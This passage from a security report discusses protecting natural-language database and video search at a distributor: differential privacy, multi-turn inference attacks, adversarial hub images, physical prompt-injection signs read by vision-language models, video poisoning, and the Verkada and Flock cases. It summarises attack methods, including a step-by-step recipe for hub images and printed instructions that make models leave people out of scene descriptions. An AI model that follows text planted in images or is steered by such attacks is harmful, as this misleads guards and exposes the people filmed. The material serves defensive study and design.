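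| People in the group | Average error, ε = 1 | Average error, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $1,000 |

With ε = 1 for each answer, the attempt to work out Moss's salary would be off by $150,000 on average. But the dock average would also be too inaccurate to use, so this method suits a large employer better than the distributor. It also works only for counts, totals and averages, not for a list of customers' names, which has no number to add noise to.

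*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the noise that differential privacy adds to query results, using an existing test set, SecureSQL. The average error was 10.08 at ε = 0.1 and 1.04 at ε = 1, close to the 10 and 1 that the formula gives for a count. The paper also gave differential privacy a score of zero for correct answers, because a noisy result doesn't match the reference exactly. That score understates how useful the results are to a manager who needs only a rough average.

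Each further answer weakens the protection. *Differential Privacy*, a chapter in an online textbook, explains that under the basic rule the ε values of successive answers add up, so the data's owner must divide a fixed total among all queries. If the total is 1 and the system must answer 20 queries, each gets ε = 0.05, and the average error for a group of 1,000 rises from $100 to $2,000. An agent that runs five queries per user question would use up this total after four questions.

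If the system ignores this limit and adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can average repeated answers to cancel out the noise. In simulated sessions, *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that at ε = 0.05 an attacker's error in reconstructing private values fell from 16.4% after one query to 6.4% after 16. Adding noise once to the underlying values, and calculating every answer from those noisy values, kept the error at 22.8% however many queries followed. However, this noise has to be large enough to protect each value separately.

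A vendor can call a product differentially private at almost any ε, so a buyer should ask what ε is, what it covers and what happens when the total ε allowed is used up. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is US government guidance on judging such claims.

### Checking a whole conversation

A model can also review the earlier questions before answering the next one. Liu and colleagues trained small open models to do this. Their system, SafeNLIDB, receives the database's structure, the privacy rules in plain language, the conversation so far and the new question. It reasons about what the answers would reveal together, then judges the request safe or unsafe and writes the SQL. Ordinary code withholds the query if the request was judged unsafe.

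To test it, Liu and colleagues built ShieldSQL, a set of 540 conversations with nine kinds of attack. Of these, aggregation inference is most like the two averages. In a complement query, the attacker asks for everyone, then for everyone without some private condition. The people missing from the second list have the condition.

| Model | Aggregation inference caught | Complement queries caught | Safe conversations allowed | All verdicts correct |
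| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 52% | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 92% | 91% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 84% | 92% | 79% |
| SafeNLIDB, based on Llama 3 8B | 80% | 96% | 84% | 85% |

Training made a small model better at this than much larger ones from the same period. But ShieldSQL came from the same process as the training data. On SecureSQL, which other researchers had built, SafeNLIDB judged 64.4% of cases correctly, against 61.6% for DeepSeek-V3. SafeNLIDB also gave the right result for only 34% of the safe requests in ShieldSQL. A model that misses one aggregation attack in five protects salaries poorly, since a manager can rephrase the question and try again.

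Liu and colleagues also compared SafeNLIDB with simpler rules. One rule searched all the SQL in a conversation for sensitive columns and values. Given correct SQL, it caught 80% of the aggregation attacks but blocked 40% of the safe conversations. The results for the rules may be unreliable, because two different rules have identical scores in all ten categories but different overall scores.

The ShieldSQL conversations average only two questions, and most of the methods tested became less accurate as conversations grew longer. A real attacker can also open a new chat, or wait a month between the two averages. The system should therefore keep a history for each person rather than each chat. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) does this in a formal model, where the decision on each query depends on what that user has already asked. Two managers can still ask for one average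 each and combine the answers. Pooling everyone's history would prevent that, but then one manager's question could cause the system to refuse another's.

The same problem arises when a company divides its data among several agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested agents that each held harmless pieces of a private fact. Having each agent reason about what the asker might be trying to learn reduced leakage but made ordinary answers considerably worse. Having the agents consult one another before replying struck a better balance between preventing leaks and answering well. At the distributor, a shift-planning agent could hold the hours and a budgeting agent the wages, and neither alone would have a reason to refuse a question about Moss.

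## Securing natural-language search over recorded video

Outsiders can get text into the distributor's database only by filling in a form or supplying data. They can get text into the footage index more easily, for example by parking at the loading dock with a sign in the windscreen. Anyone who passes one of the 40 cameras adds something to the index that the recorder's search uses.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attack on a working recorder through its natural-language search. The evidence on such attacks comes from laboratory tests, almost all of it using ordinary photographs and online videos. Outsiders have gained access to real cameras, but by other means.

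### Tags that outsiders can influence

If a language model writes SQL to search a recorder's tags, the recorder has the same weaknesses as the sales search and needs the same narrow account and query validator. But a footage search rarely needs free-form SQL, because the model can fill in a parameterised query with values chosen from fixed lists, such as vehicle type and colour.

Most tags can't carry an injection, because the video analytics software also picks them from fixed lists. Number plates are an exception, because plate-reading software copies text from the scene into the database, and a driver can display other text where the plate should be. Code should reject any reading that is too long for a plate or contains characters that plates don't use. If the recorder also stores longer text, such as company names on lorries, the distributor should treat that column as untrusted, like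 the messages in the tickets table.

A thief can also defeat tags without technical skill by changing jackets between two cameras, so an empty search result doesn't prove that somebody wasn't there.

### Images that match almost any search

Similarity search has no query syntax to inject commands into, but an attacker may be able to make a picture whose embedding is close to those of many searches at once. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, call this an adversarial hub. They make one in four steps:

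1. Collect about 100 sample searches and compute the embedding *t*(*q*) of each search *q*.
2. Scale each embedding to length 1 and average them: *c* = (1/100) × Σ *t*(*q*) / ‖*t*(*q*)‖.
3. Take any picture and adjust its pixels, step by step, until its embedding points in nearly the same direction as *c*.
4. Keep every colour value within 16 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 255, so that people still see the same picture.

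The researchers added one hub at a time to 5,000 ordinary photographs from the MS COCO collection, then ran 25,000 captions as searches. With the ImageBind embedding model, the hub ranked first in 21,136 searches. The unaltered photograph that ranked first most often did so in 102.

Cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after scaling both to length 1, explains the result. The average similarity was 0.311 between a photograph and its own caption, and 0.392 between a picture aligned with *c* and captions in general. The aligned picture therefore typically matched a caption better than the photograph the caption described.

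A single hub does little to hide evidence. The right photograph was among the top ten results in 79.8% of searches after the attack, compared with 81.0% before it. However, an attacker who could add 50 hubs might fill a list of 50 results.

An attacker can also aim hubs at one subject. Hubs aimed at a cluster of related searches came first in all of those searches but in only 8.6% of searches overall, which makes them harder to notice and block. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that lowers the score of any picture that matches too many typical searches. It reduced the share of searches in which general hubs came first from 85% to zero, but targeted hubs still came first in 95% of the searches they were aimed at.

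Attackers do best when they know the embedding model or have a similar one. Hubs made with other models came first in 77% of searches on ImageBind, which closely resembles one of those models, but in only 0.2% on AudioCLIP, which is less similar. The researchers also attacked a demonstration system from the database company Pinecone without knowing its exact model. That system searches with a picture instead of words, and the hub came first in 7.5% of searches and reached the top five in 32%.

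The hard part of attacking a recorder this way is getting the picture into the footage. Zhang and colleagues controlled every pixel of a file and did not test a hub that had been printed and filmed. A dock camera films through a lens in changing light and then compresses the video. The attack is more plausible if the recorder accepts files, such as dashcam clips from drivers or videos that customers send with a complaint. The distributor can keep imported clips in a separate index, which is searched only when the guard chooses to include it.

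Experiments on other media also suggest that the attacker's access to the model matters. In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) altered videos from three public datasets so that they ranked first for several searches at once. Their method beat earlier ones by over 30% on average with full access to the model, but by only about 4% when the attacker knew just the video's general category. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) tested searches over images of document pages and reports that a picture meant to match every question worked only with full access.

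Someone in front of a camera can try to mislead a video search with large printed words. CLIP models, the type that Verkada and Frigate use, respond to text in a picture as well as to objects. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. A white van with FORKLIFT painted on its side might therefore rank lower in a search for "white van" and higher in one for "forklift", though the benchmark did not test this on a recorder.

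In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) attacked software that detects unusual events in video. Their own detector resembles similarity search because it compares each stretch of video with the embeddings of the words "normal" and "abnormal". The attack makes tiny changes to the video that raise the anomaly scores of normal frames and lower those of abnormal ones. Existing detectors became much less accurate on benchmarks that include UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos. Training on altered video helped, although the paper gives two different figures for the average improvement, 71% and nearly 53%.

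This attacker has to know the model's internals and change the digital video before the detector receives it. Anyone in that position could also replace the video, but a guard would be more likely to notice the replacement.

### Signs that a model follows as instructions

When a vision-language model describes footage, for example as "a white van reverses towards the dock", text in the picture can influence the description in two ways. A sign could make the model describe the dock as empty, so that a later search misses the van. The model could also copy the sign's text into the description. When the assistant that answers the guard's questions reads that description days later, the copied text is an indirect injection, much like the planted support ticket.

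In an early example, an employee of the security company Lakera held up a sheet of paper, and OpenAI's GPT-4V left that person out of its description of the scene. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 later models by printing malicious sentences, placing them in real indoor scenes and taking more than 200 photographs with smart glasses. In the scenario most relevant to a recorder, a sign carries an instruction to output a fixed phrase instead of analysing the scene. The table gives the share of photographs in which this worked, with and without a defence that blurs suspicious text.

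| Model | No defence | Suspicious text blurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 0% |

Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from only 26 photographs. A model that resists one sign may still follow another. Gemini 3 Flash mostly ignored the sign in the table, but a different one made it describe a person negatively in 92% of photographs. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that models differ too much in their vulnerability for one defence to suit them all.

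The blurring defence finds all the text in a picture. A small language model scores how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, from 0 to 1, and software blurs everything above 0.7. A recorder could do this before writing its descriptions. But Li and colleagues tested the defence on their existing signs, not on signs designed to get past it. A warehouse also has many legitimate instructions, such as "Stop and report to reception", and blurring those could make descriptions less useful.

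### How large a sign has to be

Li and colleagues took most of their photographs from within two metres. When they increased the distance from one metre to two and a half, the success rate fell from 67% to 29% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to zero on GPT-4o. Most surveillance cameras are more than two and a half metres from what they record.

Ling, Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size more directly in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). They put instructions on everyday objects, such as paper bags, in simulated streets and homes, and tested ten older models. The table shows success rates in the simulated city by how much of the picture the object filled.

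| Model | 13% of picture | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 92% | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 98% | 72% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91% | 24% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the distributor's dock camera captures an area 10 metres wide and 5.6 metres high where the vans stop, or 56 square metres. A sheet of A4 paper would fill about 0.1% of the picture. A sign would have to measure 2.8 square metres to fill 5%, which would fit on the side of a lorry but not on a sheet in the windscreen.

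If each person is cropped out of the frame before being described, the same sheet fills a larger share of the image, about 6% of a crop 0.6 metres wide and 1.8 metres high. But cropping adds no detail. If the camera records 1,920 pixels across those 10 metres, a sheet held sideways is only 57 pixels wide, too few for a readable sentence, though a few large words on a jacket might still be legible. Cameras that zoom in are more exposed, as are cameras at doors and counters, where people come close.

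In a small test by Ling and colleagues, four models given the name Nova all obeyed a sign addressed to Nova, and none obeyed the same sign addressed to Bob. The distributor gains a little protection by keeping its assistant's name off public material.

These experiments used smart glasses, simulators and a ground vehicle, not surveillance cameras. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes tests closer to a guard's search, in which misleading signs targeted models that guide drones, including drones on a search mission.

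### Altered pictures and missed moments

A picture can also mislead an assistant without containing any text. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used AI to edit one detail of a relevant photograph. The captioning model tends to describe the whole scene and overlook the detail, so the caption looks harmless and the right search still finds the picture. When a user then asks about that detail, the answering model sees the edited version and gives the attacker's answer. In collections of 30,000 ordinary photographs, the complete attack worked in 40% to 65% of cases, depending on the system.

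For the distributor, this could be an imported photograph of a van with a false number plate. Search results should therefore show whether each picture came from the company's own cameras or from outside.

Models that describe video can miss events because they look at only some of the frames. In an example from *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), a system takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, or one every eight seconds. A four-second theft at a random moment would fall between two frames about half the time, even without an attack.

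Some systems instead choose the frames that best match the question. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*. They inserted four-second clips of violence, crime and other harmful events into ordinary videos, then altered the clips slightly so that the selection software would score them low. Across 18 combinations of model and selection method, the models missed the event in 84% to 97% of videos on average, compared with 11% to 55% when the clips were unaltered.

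The attacker again has to control the file. Re-encoding the video at a lower resolution cut the attack's success rate by 48 percentage points, so doing this to imported clips gives a recorder some protection, though the clips lose detail. The guard should also be able to play the footage around any period that the assistant describes as uneventful.

As with ticket summaries, the model that describes images should have no tools, and its descriptions should not reach a model that can switch off a camera or send email.

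### Searching only the cameras a person may view

Suppose a shift supervisor is allowed to view only the four cameras in the packing area and searches for "person carrying a box". A careless design ranks clips from all 40 cameras, takes the top 50, then removes those the supervisor isn't allowed to view. If the top 50 are spread evenly across the cameras, 50 × 4/40 = 5 clips remain. If people carry more boxes at the dock, there may be none left, even though the packing cameras recorded dozens of matches that ranked below 50th. The supervisor could wrongly conclude that little happened in the packing area.

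The design also leaks information, since a message such as "50 found, 5 shown" reveals that 45 of the best matches are on other cameras. Hiding the count only partly fixes this. If a search for a colleague's yellow coat usually returns about five clips but returns none for Tuesday night, the supervisor can guess that other cameras recorded better matches that night.

Filtering before ranking avoids both problems. The service looks up the supervisor's four cameras, compares the question only with embeddings from those cameras, and returns the best 50. In PostgreSQL with pgvector, an extension that adds embeddings, the query could be:

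```sql
SELECT f.clip_id
FROM footage_index AS f
JOIN camera_access AS a ON a.camera_id = f.camera_id
WHERE a.person = current_user
ORDER BY f.embedding <=> $1
LIMIT 50;
```

Here $1 is the embedding of the question, and the symbol before it computes the distance between two embeddings. This version requires each person to have their own database account, so nothing in the question can add a camera to the search.

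Even with this condition in the query, the database may not filter first. To save time, large systems use approximate indexes, which fetch only a limited number of close matches. With such an index, pgvector applies the conditions afterwards, so the result lists come up short again. Developers can turn on its iterative scans, which keep fetching until they find enough permitted matches or reach a limit. The distributor can also skip the approximate index. If each camera records 2,000 people and vehicles a day, four cameras produce 240,000 embeddings in 30 days, and a server can quickly compare a question with all of them.

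To test the filter, an auditor can create an account with access to one quiet camera and search for something common on the others. The account should get 50 clips from the quiet camera, if it has that many, because similarity search without a cut-off score returns the closest clips even when none is a good match.

The same permission check has to cover every other way to reach the footage:

- Thumbnails and links to clips need a check each time somebody opens them, because people forward links.
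- A "find similar" button needs a check on both the starting clip and the results.
- A written summary that draws on several cameras should be visible only to people who may view all of them.

The service should look up permissions when someone searches. If it copies them into the index when footage arrives, a supervisor who changes jobs keeps access to old clips. Similarly, if the distributor moves a camera from the packing area to the corridor outside the medical room, everyone who could see the old view can see the new one.

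Camera permissions can't stop a guard from using permitted cameras to follow a former partner, which calls for controls on the purpose of searches.

### The index as a second copy

The footage index contains much of the sensitive information in the footage, and its smaller size makes it easier to steal. If each embedding has 512 four-byte numbers, the distributor's 40 cameras add about 164 megabytes to the index a day, or 4.9 gigabytes in 30 days. The video for the same period, at 4 megabits per second per camera, takes up about 52 terabytes. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy the index in under seven minutes, but copying the video would take 48 days.

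Embeddings don't make people in the video anonymous. A thief who has the index and the embedding model used to build it can type "person in a wheelchair" and get a ranked list of cameras and times. Descriptions and thumbnails are even easier to use. The index therefore needs the same access controls and encryption as the recordings.

The index also needs the same expiry date as the footage. Suppose the recorder overwrites footage after 30 days, but the index is in a separate database with no time limit. A search in December could still reveal that someone in a yellow coat used the side door on 3 March, although nobody could play the clip to check. If the index expires first, a search finds nothing even though the footage exists, and the guard may wrongly report that there is none.

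Deleting a clip should also delete its embeddings, tags, descriptions and thumbnails. Copies can remain in caches, backups, the assistant's chat history and an old index left over from a previous model. Some vector databases mark an entry as deleted but don't remove it until later. The distributor can test deletion by filming someone with an unusual object, deleting the clip, then searching for the object and looking for leftover records. If the company keeps a clip for an investigation, it should keep only that clip's index entries and continue deleting other clips and their entries on schedule.

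### The recorder's accounts and the Verkada breach

The search service often needs two accounts on the recorder. The program that builds the index has to read video from all 40 cameras, but it doesn't need permission to delete recordings, move cameras or create users. The search box only needs to read the index, and should fetch clips with the rights of the person asking. If a developer gives both programs the recorder's administrator password, one misled assistant or stolen password can expose everything on the recorder.

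A breach at Verkada shows how much video a single privileged account can expose. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a hacker had access to more than 150,000 live customer cameras in March 2021 and could view patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. ID Tech Wire's *Security Camera Maker Reaches $2.95M Settlement with FTC* reports that the intruders used an administrator-level account, but WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024) reports that they accessed footage from a limited number of customers.

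The US government's complaint alleged that Verkada failed to require unique and complex passwords, adequately encrypt customer data or secure its network. WilmerHale adds that Verkada allegedly had no central logging or alerting. In December 2020, an earlier intruder installed malware in Verkada's cloud systems that went unnoticed for three weeks. ID Tech Wire reports that security firms then recommended better monitoring, but Verkada did not introduce it before the March breach.

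Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* dates the case to 30 August 2024. Verkada agreed to a security programme with outside audits. The terms listed in JD Supra's *Camera Company Will Pay $2.95 Million to Settle Security Claims* include multi-factor login, annual tests and yearly compliance certifications for twenty years. The $2.95 million penalty was for marketing emails, not the breach. The case was settled, so no trial tested the allegations.

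The breach shows that the distributor's camera permissions offer no protection against someone with an administrator account. It is not evidence about prompt injection, because the intruders did not use a language query. A buyer of a cloud system should ask which of the vendor's employees can view customers' footage, and whether customers get a record each time one does.

### Network exposure and the Flock cameras

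404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that Flock Safety, which supplies US police forces, had left at least 60 of its Condor cameras open to the internet. These cameras can follow people and zoom in on their faces. In December 2025, anyone could watch live video, download 30 days of recordings, read log files and change settings without an account or password. A reporter stood at a crossroads in California and watched himself on his phone through one of the cameras.

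Two researchers had found many of the cameras with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* reports that outsiders could also delete video. Flock confirmed the exposure but called it an isolated configuration problem that affected a small number of units in a test of mobile networks. The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) classes the exposure as an incident that caused actual harm.

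As with Verkada, the outsiders did not need a language query. They went straight to the cameras' own control pages, so filtering by camera, checking queries and logging searches would not have helped. A shorter retention period would have left them less video to download. Storing a second copy of important clips elsewhere protects against deletion.

The distributor should put the recorder and cameras on a separate network with no direct access from the internet, and require remote users to connect through a virtual private network (VPN) with multi-factor login. A camera with its own mobile connection bypasses the office firewall, so the company needs a list of any such cameras. An auditor can look up the company's public IP addresses on Shodan, then try to open the recorder, index database and camera control pages from a phone outside the company's network.

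## Controlling who searches footage, and for what

Suppose a guard at the distributor types "woman in a yellow coat" every evening to find out when a former partner leaves work. The login is valid, the guard is allowed to view all 40 cameras, and the search doesn't harm the recorder. Only the purpose is wrong, and software can't infer the purpose from the query.

There appears to be no public count of how often people misuse language search over video. The closest evidence concerns automatic licence plate readers, roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and store each plate with the place and time. In August 2026, The Washington Post counted at least 50 US law-enforcement officials accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. Of those cases, 46 involved Flock Safety cameras.

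The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over license plate readers, lists 197 incidents in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). Some are wrongful stops after a faulty alert, not misuse by an officer. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails* describes an officer in Haines City, Florida, who allegedly looked up his estranged wife's vehicle more than 700 times in under two years.

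Flock says misuse is rare, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Outsiders cannot check this, because the only known cases are those that somebody noticed. But those cases show that a person with a valid account can misuse a search tool for a long time before anyone steps in.

### Searching without a plate, a name or an incident

An officer normally needs a person's license plate number to follow them through plate readers, but can search video by description knowing only roughly what they look like. This works on pedestrians and strangers, even when nobody has reported a crime. It also returns footage of bystanders, since a search for a yellow coat shows everyone who wore one.

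Misuse also becomes harder to detect. An officer who looks up one plate 700 times leaves 700 matching log entries, which a simple count will find. But the guard can search for the same woman by her coat on Monday, her bag on Tuesday and her hair on Wednesday, and the entries will look unrelated. The distributor should therefore record which clips the guard opened as well as the search text. If the same woman appears in 30 opened clips and none relates to an incident, a reviewer has good reason to ask why the guard opened them.

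### FreeForm and its blocked words

Flock Safety launched FreeForm in February 2025 as a plain-language search for vehicles (Flock Safety, 2025), and it now covers people too. Thomas (2026), writing for the company in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, says officers can search for people only on video cameras, not on plate readers. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example search and states that the tool doesn't use facial recognition. Users can also search cameras that businesses and campuses share with them, and receive alerts about new matches. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that officers can mark out part of a city and have the software watch it until someone matching a description, such as "person wearing scrubs", appears.

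Police use Flock to search for people by description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, including "person on skateboard" and some that mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. *Data update* (2026), from HaveIBeenFlocked, a campaign site that works with public records, found searches in Dunwoody, Georgia, for a "light skin male with black hoodie and red shoes", "banana" and "GRINCH".

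Flock restricts what officers can search for. According to Thomas, searches for slurs, sexual innuendo and people's names return no results. Thomas says searches that touch on freedom of speech, religion or assembly trigger a warning, but the user can continue, and the search goes to a superior for review. However, Thomas also writes that searches such as "Star of David" should return no results. A buyer would need to know whether Flock blocks these searches or only warns the officer, since a warning lets the officer decide whether to continue.

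The published evidence that the blocking works is a demonstration in which a Flock employee tried two phrases. The software blocked "Star of David" and allowed "cowboy hat". The Dunwoody log entry about skin tone suggests that the filter has gaps but doesn't prove it, because logs can also contain blocked searches.

Word blocking helps prevent searches that single out a race or religion, although a determined user can describe a symbol without naming it. It does not stop the guard at the distributor, because there is no reason to forbid the words "yellow coat".

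### An assistant that looks for suspicious patterns

OS Investigate, another Flock product, is an assistant that can combine vehicle sightings with police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial identity databases. WIRED reconstructed it in August 2026 from files exposed through Flock's login pages, and The Next Web summarises the findings. WIRED counted 19 ready-made prompts that search for patterns, 14 of which need no plate, name or physical description. An officer supplies a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the assistant returns people or vehicles that fit. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reports that it can also search an area drawn on a map for people who match a physical description.

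One prompt looks for vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Such a lead can be weak. If 20,000 vehicles pass through a shopping district in that time and 1,000 of them fit the pattern, including all five that belong to shoplifters, 995 of the results, or 99.5%, belong to ordinary shoppers. The assistant can then link the plates to names, addresses and relatives.

Flock told WIRED that OS Investigate is separate from the plate-reader product, is still in development with a small group of police partners, and may change before any wider release. The company did not dispute the features that WIRED described. WIRED could not see the model's instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so the tool may have limits that do not appear in the exposed files.

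Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told WIRED that the tool lets police go fishing for crimes, and that the wording of a prompt can lead the AI towards finding one. The ACLU had objected similarly to Flock's earlier searches for vehicles that travel together, saying they used cameras "to generate suspicion" and not only to investigate it. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, told Stateline that with such tools police would start from an answer and have to work backwards to check it.

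Requiring a case number works poorly for this kind of search. If nobody has reported a crime, there is no case, so the officer has to use a number from another case or search without one. The assistant decides which records to open, so a reviewer needs a log of every person whose details it looked up, as well as the officer's prompt.

### Asking for a reason

Many search systems prompt users to give a reason for each search. This takes little effort, and Flock's users have done it for years, so their logs show what people write when nobody checks.

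| Whose searches | Period | What the reason field contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies nationwide, 11.4 million searches | Six months | Only "investigation" in about 14.5%; only dots in 22,743 |
| Norfolk, Virginia, 230,000 searches | Two years | "cj", "stolen" or "inv" in nearly a third |
| Waukesha County sheriff, Wisconsin | January 2024 to July 2025 | Only "investigation" or a variant in more than 6,700; "f" in 806 |
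| Buford City Schools police, Georgia | January 2025 to March 2026 | School residency checks in more than 375, over half of the total |

Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gave the nationwide figures to the Wisconsin Examiner for *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025). By those figures, about 1.65 million searches in half a year had no stated reason beyond the word "investigation". The Institute for Justice discovered through its lawsuit that one officer in Norfolk repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

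A search logged with a vague reason may still be proper. The Waukesha sheriff's spokesperson replied that "investigation" covers everything from missing people to homicides, and that deputies record their searches in case reports. But a reader of the log can't tell those searches from one a deputy ran to check on an ex-wife. A precise reason may be false. The officer in Haines City allegedly entered "Drugs/Narcotics" for some of his searches, although his wife was not under investigation.

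Stated reasons work best at revealing uses that officers consider normal. In its 2026 analysis of millions of searches, EFF found police using plate readers to check whether pupils lived in a school's district, to vet job applicants and, at 26 agencies, to follow up noise complaints. Officers had openly recorded these purposes, and school officials in Buford defended their residency checks as a way to catch fraud. The public could then debate whether plate readers should be used this way.

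However, somebody has to read the reasons given for searches. EFF reported in November 2025 that more than 80 agencies had given reasons containing slurs or stereotypes about Romani people, often with no mention of a crime. The searches ran through the systems of thousands of other departments, and apparently none of them objected. When EFF asked, several departments promised to change their wording. Fairfax County, Virginia, defended its wording, saying that detectives must use the exact terms already attached to a case.

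### Filters and menus

Flock also built filters that act on the reason an officer gives for a search. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) explains that if the reason relates to immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search leaves out every network that has the filter on. ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that officers soon learned to get around an early version by typing "investigation" or "hehehe".

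A second weakness of the filters is that the platform does not store or log prohibited queries, though Flock presents this as a strength. A blocked attempt, like a refused database query, can be the first sign of misuse, especially if the same person tries again a minute later with a different reason. The policy also seems to conflict with Thomas's statement that Flock permanently logs every search, unless the company doesn't count a blocked attempt as a search. The distributor should log refusals in full.

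In December 2025 Flock made officers choose an offence from a menu based on the categories in national crime statistics. In *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Colwell argues that this makes audit reports clearer. The menu does stop officers from entering dots instead of a reason, and it lets an auditor compare how often each officer gives each offence. But the ACLU points out that it also gives officers a list of acceptable answers, so someone who wants to hide a search no longer has to make up a reason.

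### Tying each search to a case

Requiring a case number is better than requiring a reason because someone can check the number against another record, and that check matters more than the number itself. EFF's *Flock Safety's Feature Updates Cannot Make Automated License Plate Readers Safe* (2025) warns that officers can reuse a genuine case number for an unauthorised search, and software that checks only the format will accept it.

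At the distributor, the recorder could require an incident number from the log that the shift supervisors keep. Ordinary code can then check several things before it runs the search:

- The incident exists, is still open, and was opened by someone other than the guard.
- The guard is working on it.
- The search covers only the hours around the incident and the cameras near it.

Restricting each search to footage from around the place and time of a real incident limits misuse, even if a guard lies about the purpose. If pallets went missing from the dock on Tuesday night, the guard can search the dock and the yard from Tuesday afternoon to Wednesday morning. The guard can type "woman in a yellow coat", but the search won't cover the staff entrance on Thursday. A supervisor must approve any wider search.

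The scheme can block guards who need to search before anyone has opened an incident, for example when a child is lost on the premises. An emergency bypass solves this if somebody reviews every use of it the next day. A guard and a supervisor could also collude to open a false incident, although the record would show both their names.

### Flock's changes of August 2026

On 13 August 2026, after a summer of arrests, Flock's chief executive announced a set of changes. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, gives the details:

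| Change | Applies to | Exception or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plate data kept for 7 days by default, down from 30 | New customers | Existing customers keep their current period, and any customer may choose another |
| Evidence Mode, which preserves data for active investigations | Customers who adopt the 7 days get it free | |
| Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches | All police customers by the end of 2026 | The agency's own administrator reviews the flags |
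| Automatic lockout | Users whose activity meets set criteria | An administrator can restore access |
| Case codes | All police searches by the end of 2026 | Officers may bypass the rule in emergencies, and each bypass gets a flag |
| Offence filtering | Cities can choose which offences other agencies may search their cameras for | Depends on the searcher naming the true offence |

Case codes had been optional since July 2025. Engadget's *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse* (2026) reports that Langley told The Verge "we got this one wrong" about not requiring them earlier. The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* reports that the code has to come from the agency's records system. Langley does not state whether Flock's software checks that the case is real, open and assigned to the officer. Without such a check, the rule does not prevent the reuse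 that EFF described.

Reactions were mostly unenthusiastic. The ACLU said several of the measures repeated ones that had failed, but conceded that shorter retention might be a step in the right direction. The Center for Democracy and Technology said the changes repackaged the same "Just Trust Us" policy. Chuck Wexler, head of the Police Executive Research Forum, told reporters that police departments' own policies were more likely than a company's changes to strike the right balance.

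As of early December 2026, no independent evaluation appears to be public, and the deadline for the compulsory parts has not passed. The evidence so far comes from audits by police departments and from the experience of agencies that turned the tools on early.

### Recording misuse and preventing it

A log records a search after it has happened. If the guard learns on Monday evening that a former partner left by the side door at 18:10, a reviewer who reads the log in March can discipline the guard but can't undo the disclosure. A log prevents misuse only by deterring people, and it deters them only if they believe somebody will read it. The officer in Haines City knew the system recorded his searches and allegedly ran hundreds anyway.

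Flock describes its lockout as a way to intervene early "rather than simply documenting misuse after the fact" (quoted in Scripps News, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). The underlying tool, Audit Assistance, looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or searches by an off-duty officer. Techlicious also lists searches for one plate under several case numbers, a reasonable way to catch borrowed case numbers.

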